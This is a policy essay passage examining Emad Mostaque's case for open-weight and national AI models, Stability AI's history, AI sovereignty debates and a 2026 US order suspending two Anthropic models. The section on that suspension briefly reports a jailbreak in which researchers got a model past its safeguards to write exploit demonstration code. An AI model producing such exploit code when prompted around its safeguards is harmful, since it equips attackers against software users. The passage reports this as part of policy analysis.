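Mostaque said that he would accept regulation because it would be a democratic decision, and that he preferred public institutions to "closed rooms". But released weights can't be recalled, so a release settles part of the question before any institution has considered it. The few developers who publish the weights take away the public's veto as well as OpenAI's. If the weights stay closed, a company makes the decision, but a legislature can still overrule the company later.

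### Who owns the computers

Mostaque's argument also assumes that power over AI lies mainly in the weights. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disputed this in Nature in 2024, in "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and extend. But building and running AI at scale also takes data, human labour, software tools and computing power, and a few large companies control much of this. Those companies can benefit from openness, because outsiders improve their tools for free and rent their machines to run the results. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone will not spread power.

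Stability's history supports this objection. Mostaque said on the TWIML podcast that "we wouldn't be here" if Amazon had not built the company's cluster, and he told Mercury that the cluster cost $5 million a month. So a company that promised independence from big technology firms was one of their larger customers. The objection applies less to models that already exist. Someone with Stable Diffusion on a laptop can keep using it without Amazon, but still depends on whoever can afford to train its successor.

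Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, asks in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) where the money for open models will come from. He thinks that open models may reduce the concentration of power, but points out that open-source software relies mostly on donated labour, while training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. He suspects that Chinese industrial policy is partly funding the open models now catching up with American ones. If he is right, people who use those models to avoid depending on a Californian company may be depending on the Chinese state for the next version.

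### The predictions of February 2023

Mostaque believed that government money would let open developers outspend closed ones. On No Priors he predicted that base models would all be open and that companies would compete in the later stages, such as training a model to follow instructions or adapting it to medicine. He also expected small models to "outperform large models massively" within five years. He said that with the computing power available to Stability, "there's no way that private enterprise can keep up with us".

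Mostaque's claim to have more computing power than Microsoft or Google is hard to reconcile with his own figures. He cited a grant of seven million hours on Summit, a US government supercomputer. That equals about 800 processors or machines running continuously for a year, depending on whether he meant processor hours or machine hours. Three months earlier, he had told Biewald that Stability's cluster had 4,000 A100 chips, and that he knew of three clusters under construction elsewhere, each about fifteen times as powerful.

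Base models have not all become open. In late 2026 the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Mostaque told Biewald, more accurately, that "open source will always lag closed source", because a closed developer can take any open model and add to it. He was right, but this weakens his economic case, because if open models always lag, closed companies will have something better to sell and can still decide who gets it.

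He was better at predicting the progress of small models. He expected models as good as ChatGPT to run on smartphones within five years, and it took fourteen months. In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights that ran on an iPhone and rivalled GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on standard tests. Large models improved too, and small ones have not overtaken them. But for Mostaque's political argument, it matters more that people can have a competent model on their own devices, because no company can withdraw it, even if better models exist elsewhere.

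### The licence and the resignation

Stability needed funding to give its models away. In January 2023 Mostaque told Smith that his investors fully supported him and that there was "no commercialisation pressure or anything like that". Mathews and Garfinkle found that by the end of that month Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner on Stability's board, had told the company it should hire a new chief executive. Later that year Lightspeed, the other lead investor, questioned the company's cash position and said that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before.

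In December 2023 Stability began charging businesses to use its newest models, through a membership scheme that started at $20 a month for small businesses. Researchers and hobbyists could still use the models free. In July 2024, after Mostaque had left, Stability made commercial use free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue. People could still download and modify the weights, and the older versions of Stable Diffusion kept their irrevocable licence. But larger businesses now needed the company's permission to use the new models. Mostaque had objected to this kind of control, though Stability enforced it by contract rather than by keeping the models on its own servers.

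Stability was founded to stop a few people from controlling AI, but Mostaque held a great deal of power within the company. In October 2023 Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership demanding that he step down and that the company negotiate a sale. Coatue could not force him out because he held a majority of the votes. Dan Jeffries, an early adviser and briefly an executive, told Mathews and Garfinkle that "the only strategy ever executed there was Emad's".

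When Mostaque resigned in March 2024, he said that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business" and mentioned how hard the job was. On X he also said that concentrated power in AI is bad for everyone and that he was stepping down to do something about it. This political reason may well have been sincere, but he was also leaving a company in trouble.

His new project was decentralised AI, in which many organisations would run their own models and connect them. He said it would focus on models for particular countries, sciences and industries, and on "the protocols and infrastructure to pull them together". The project is a more direct answer to Widder and colleagues than Stability was, because it tries to spread control of the infrastructure as well as the weights. It also requires many separate organisations to fund their computing, which Stability struggled to do.

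## The claim that every nation needs its own model

Mostaque's third reason for open models was that countries need their own, by which he meant models that suit a country's language and culture and that people there control. Across his interviews, the argument has four premises: models reflect their makers' language and values; countries will depend on models for schools, health care and government; a foreign supplier can withdraw access; and a country can afford to build its own.

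Mostaque asked "whose ethics" a model should follow, and said on The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese, Californian, Muslim and Jewish ethics all differ. Some governments share this worry. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's SEA-LION project aims partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan wanted its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, whose developers must respect "core socialist" values.

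He expected dependence to come quickly. On No Priors in February 2023, he said that six British headteachers had phoned him over Christmas because their pupils were using ChatGPT for homework. Asian governments about to put tens of billions into AI were asking him how they could have their own versions. His usual example of a supplier withdrawing access was OpenAI's exclusion of Ukraine. He also borrowed an argument from Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that organisations tend to restrict access to infrastructure once they earn money from it.

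The premise about cost is the weakest. In February 2023 Mostaque put the price of training "a GPT" at about $10 million and falling, and said that AI, unlike a 5G network, did not have continuous costs. Ten million dollars might have paid for one training run, but not for the data, the staff or the computers needed to serve a whole population. A model from early 2023 would also be badly out of date by now, so a country has to keep paying for new ones.

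### From a shared base to a national model

Mostaque planned for open developers to train general base models that every country could use. Each country would then add a model trained on its own data and run it on computers it controlled. He thought combining separate national models would work better than training one model in many languages.

Stability would do much of this work for a fee. Mostaque said that only about 100 people in the world could train such models, and that his staff would go into the data centres of governments and large companies to train models "that they control". A government seeking independence from OpenAI would therefore have depended on Stability at first.

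The national models did not have to be open. Mostaque said that Stability's open models would serve as the standard, and that the company would make private models from them for its customers. A government needs to hold the weights of its model to control it, but does not need to publish them. This part of his case therefore supports open base models much more than open national ones.

### The Intelligent Internet

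After leaving Stability, Mostaque founded the Intelligent Internet, a project that turned the idea into a three-tier design. National "hypernodes" would gather a country's medical knowledge or cultural data, keep it up to date and do the large training runs. Hospitals, banks and similar institutions would fine-tune the resulting models on smaller clusters. Individuals would run personal assistants on their own laptops and phones.

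He gave rough sizes for each tier. A hypernode would need thousands of H100s (then Nvidia's standard AI processor), give or take a factor of ten. A hospital would need 128 or 256. A personal assistant would need 16 gigabytes of memory and could run on as little as five watts. At about $30,000 a chip, a typical price at the time, 5,000 H100s would cost $150 million, fifteen times his figure from 2023, not counting buildings, power and staff. He planned to raise money through a cryptocurrency that would reward people for supporting the project.

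The new design was more modest in that it concentrated on regulated fields such as health and education, for which Mostaque thought existing models were already good enough. He said most work is like that of a cook following a recipe and does not need a chef to invent one. Besides open weights, he now wanted open data, which his earlier plan had not clearly required.

The meaning of "its own model" also changed. In December 2024 he said the world needed one health model that each country could adapt, not a million different ones, and that a cancer model would be easy to make multilingual. A Mexican version would add material from Mexico's medical textbooks. This is a better plan than building separate models for every country, but it means each nation needs only its own version and computers, and can share most of the model with everyone else.

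### Japan, India and Indonesia

When Mostaque asked on No Priors who was building the Japan model or the India model, he answered, "Well, we are." In August 2023 Stability's Japanese branch released Japanese StableLM Alpha, a language model with seven billion weights that it had trained from scratch. A larger successor followed in November, but Stability made that one by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on Japanese text.

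Fugaku-LLM comes closer to a national model. Japanese universities, the research institute RIKEN and the computer maker Fujitsu released it in 2024. Tanner and colleagues note that its developers trained it largely on public Japanese infrastructure.

The concrete project he described for India was a video model. Stability was training on hundreds of Bollywood films, soon to be thousands, under an exclusive licence from the film company Eros. An exclusively licensed film model might have made a good commercial product, but it is very different from public infrastructure for schools and hospitals. Stability does not appear to have released a general Indian model while he ran it. In 2024 the Indian government started its own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, to organise national training data and develop base models with private companies.

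The telecoms company Indosat and the technology company GoTo launched Indonesia's best-known model, Sahabat-AI, in November 2024. They too built on open models from American companies. Mostaque was right that countries would make their own models from shared open ones, but Stability played a small part in it.

Hiring Stability would also have been risky for a government. Fortune (2024) reported that by the autumn of 2023 the company was presenting itself as a takeover target and had held early talks with several possible buyers.

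### The Forbes investigation

Mostaque's promises to governments depended on people believing his claims about his connections. In June 2023 Forbes published an investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 people, that cast doubt on several of those claims. PetaPixel summarised the charges and his published rebuttal.

In pitches to investors, Mostaque listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners. Three of the four told Forbes they had no record of a partnership with Stability. UNESCO said its only link to the company was a COVID data initiative when Stability was starting out. According to PetaPixel, Mostaque's rebuttal did not address the partnership claims. He had told No Priors that he set up a COVID project with the World Bank, UNESCO and others. That may be true, but a pandemic research project did not make those bodies partners in an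 AI company.

Mostaque did answer the other charges. Forbes said he had claimed an 80 percent discount from Amazon, but a Stability spokesperson said there was no special deal. Three former employees said Amazon had threatened to cut the company off over millions in unpaid bills. Mostaque replied that Stability and Amazon had a "strategic business alliance", that Amazon had built a rare dedicated cluster for Stability, and that the two companies had resolved some "payment timing issues".

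Forbes also reported that Mostaque had said in his pitches that Stability had "co-created" the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had only made a very small donation. Mostaque said they had discussed creating products together and that he had always listed Midjourney as independent. He also said he had not yet collected his master's degree from Oxford, which the university grants its graduates without further study, but had paid the £60 fee to receive it by post.

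The reply about Amazon is somewhat convincing, since the cluster existed. The reply about Midjourney is weak, because discussing a joint product doesn't amount to creating one. For national models, the lack of a reply about the international bodies matters most. Much of what Mostaque said about governments, including his claim that Asian governments were about to spend tens of billions, is supported only by his word.

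### Training, adapting or renting

A government that wants AI in its schools can train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight one, or rent a closed one from a foreign company. Mostaque's premises mostly support adapting an open-weight model.

A country can teach an existing model its language fairly cheaply by training it further on local text. Values are harder to change, because an adapted model keeps much of what its base model learned. SEA-LION was meant to avoid West Coast bias, and its first models were trained from scratch, but later ones adapt open models from Alibaba and from two West Coast companies, Meta and Google. TAIDE also builds on Meta's Llama. A country that deeply distrusts foreign values, or fears hidden behaviour in the weights, has to train from scratch or find a base model with open training data.

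The risk that a developer will withdraw its model is a reason to hold the weights, whoever trained them. A foreign developer can refuse to release its next model but can't disable a copy on a server in Jakarta. Renting access to a model doesn't give this protection, even when the servers are in the customer's country. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes these promises as an implicit admission that American law still reaches those services.

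Cost also favours adapting an open model. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips for training the most advanced models, at an estimated 20 billion euros of public and private money. Ten million dollars would be negligible there, but it could pay for a good adaptation of an open model. Dependence on AI in schools and hospitals is the premise that supports national models least, because it is a reason to want not only a reliable supply but also the best model available, which is usually a closed one.

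### AI sovereignty and its critics

Governments now discuss these questions under the name of AI sovereignty, which broadly means a country's ability to decide for itself how the AI it depends on is built, run and used. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did more than Mostaque to spread the idea. In November 2023 he told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its sovereign AI. Nvidia sells the chips for this, and Meinhardt and colleagues put its sovereign AI business at roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. They found that Nvidia had led or supported the building of what it calls AI factories in 25 countries.

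The most common objection is that a national model usually runs on foreign hardware. American export controls on Nvidia's chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Even the Fujitsu-designed processors used to train Fugaku-LLM were made in Taiwan. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control everything AI requires, from minerals and energy to chips, data and skilled people. They recommend that governments identify their greatest dependencies and spread the risk among several suppliers. The think tanks behind their report, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take donations from several large American technology companies that might lose business if countries built everything themselves, but the point about chips is hard to dispute.

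Relying on Nvidia for chips doesn't defeat Mostaque's case, though. A country that loses its supply of chips can keep running the ones it has, perhaps for years, whereas a country that rents a model can lose access immediately. His hypernodes would need Nvidia to expand and to replace chips, but they could keep operating without its permission.

Duplication is another problem. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of these projects could produce expensive models that few people use. Shared base models would avoid much of the repeated training, but not the repeated spending on data centres.

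Mostaque said least about the objection that a government may want its own model to control what people read. China already requires developers of generative AI to register their systems and filter content, and Tanner and colleagues warn that other states could invoke sovereignty to justify censorship. Mostaque hoped that national models would explain politics to citizens and act as a "filter layer" between them and the internet. Such a filter might be useful in a democracy with a free press, but an authoritarian government would want one too. Mostaque also spoke approvingly of Asian states that get things done when they want to.

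Open weights and data would help, since outsiders could check the model for censorship and people could use a modified version. But this only works if the government publishes the model and lets people use alternatives. Mostaque wanted both openness and national control, but a government with something to hide will choose control over openness.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The risk of withdrawal became much less hypothetical after 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

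On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

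The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

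Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to a New York Times report relayed in Théodore Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*. Others suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes a less sympathetic cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who argues that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

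According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected more requests that were harmless. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the same start and end dates for the order. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had been working to ensure its "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

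A government imposed this cut-off, and the laboratory objected to it. Mostaque had usually blamed companies for such restrictions, although sanctions had also led OpenAI to exclude Ukraine. He was right that access could disappear overnight, but even a more generous company would have had to obey the order.

### Reactions abroad

*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected responses from several European politicians who treated the order as a warning. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, until that week Britain's armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted his access to Fable 5 restored and the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

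The French AI and Digital Council, in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), called the suspension a "kill switch" that deliberately targeted people outside the United States. Christakis disagrees. He points to reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and thinks they used export controls because no other law would have worked as quickly. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the order did too. His reading fits the events better, since Americans lost access as well, but it offers little reassurance to users in other countries, because he accepts that one government's decision was enough to take the models away from the whole world.

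Researchers disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Fable 5 or Mythos, and should secure access through contracts tied to data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers, because nobody can count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

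Röttger is probably right about the most advanced models. But a contract would not have helped much in June, because Anthropic had to follow the order whatever it had promised its customers. A trade threat might have shortened the suspension. A national model would not have replaced Fable 5, and Europeans could still rent Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best model, which was probably better than anything Europe had built. The case for a national model is stronger if the next order covers everything an American company sells. A country could then fall back on an open model it had already adapted and tested on its own computers, even if it normally rented something better.

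If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order would have come too late to stop people abroad from using them. But Anthropic could not have added its new filter to those copies.
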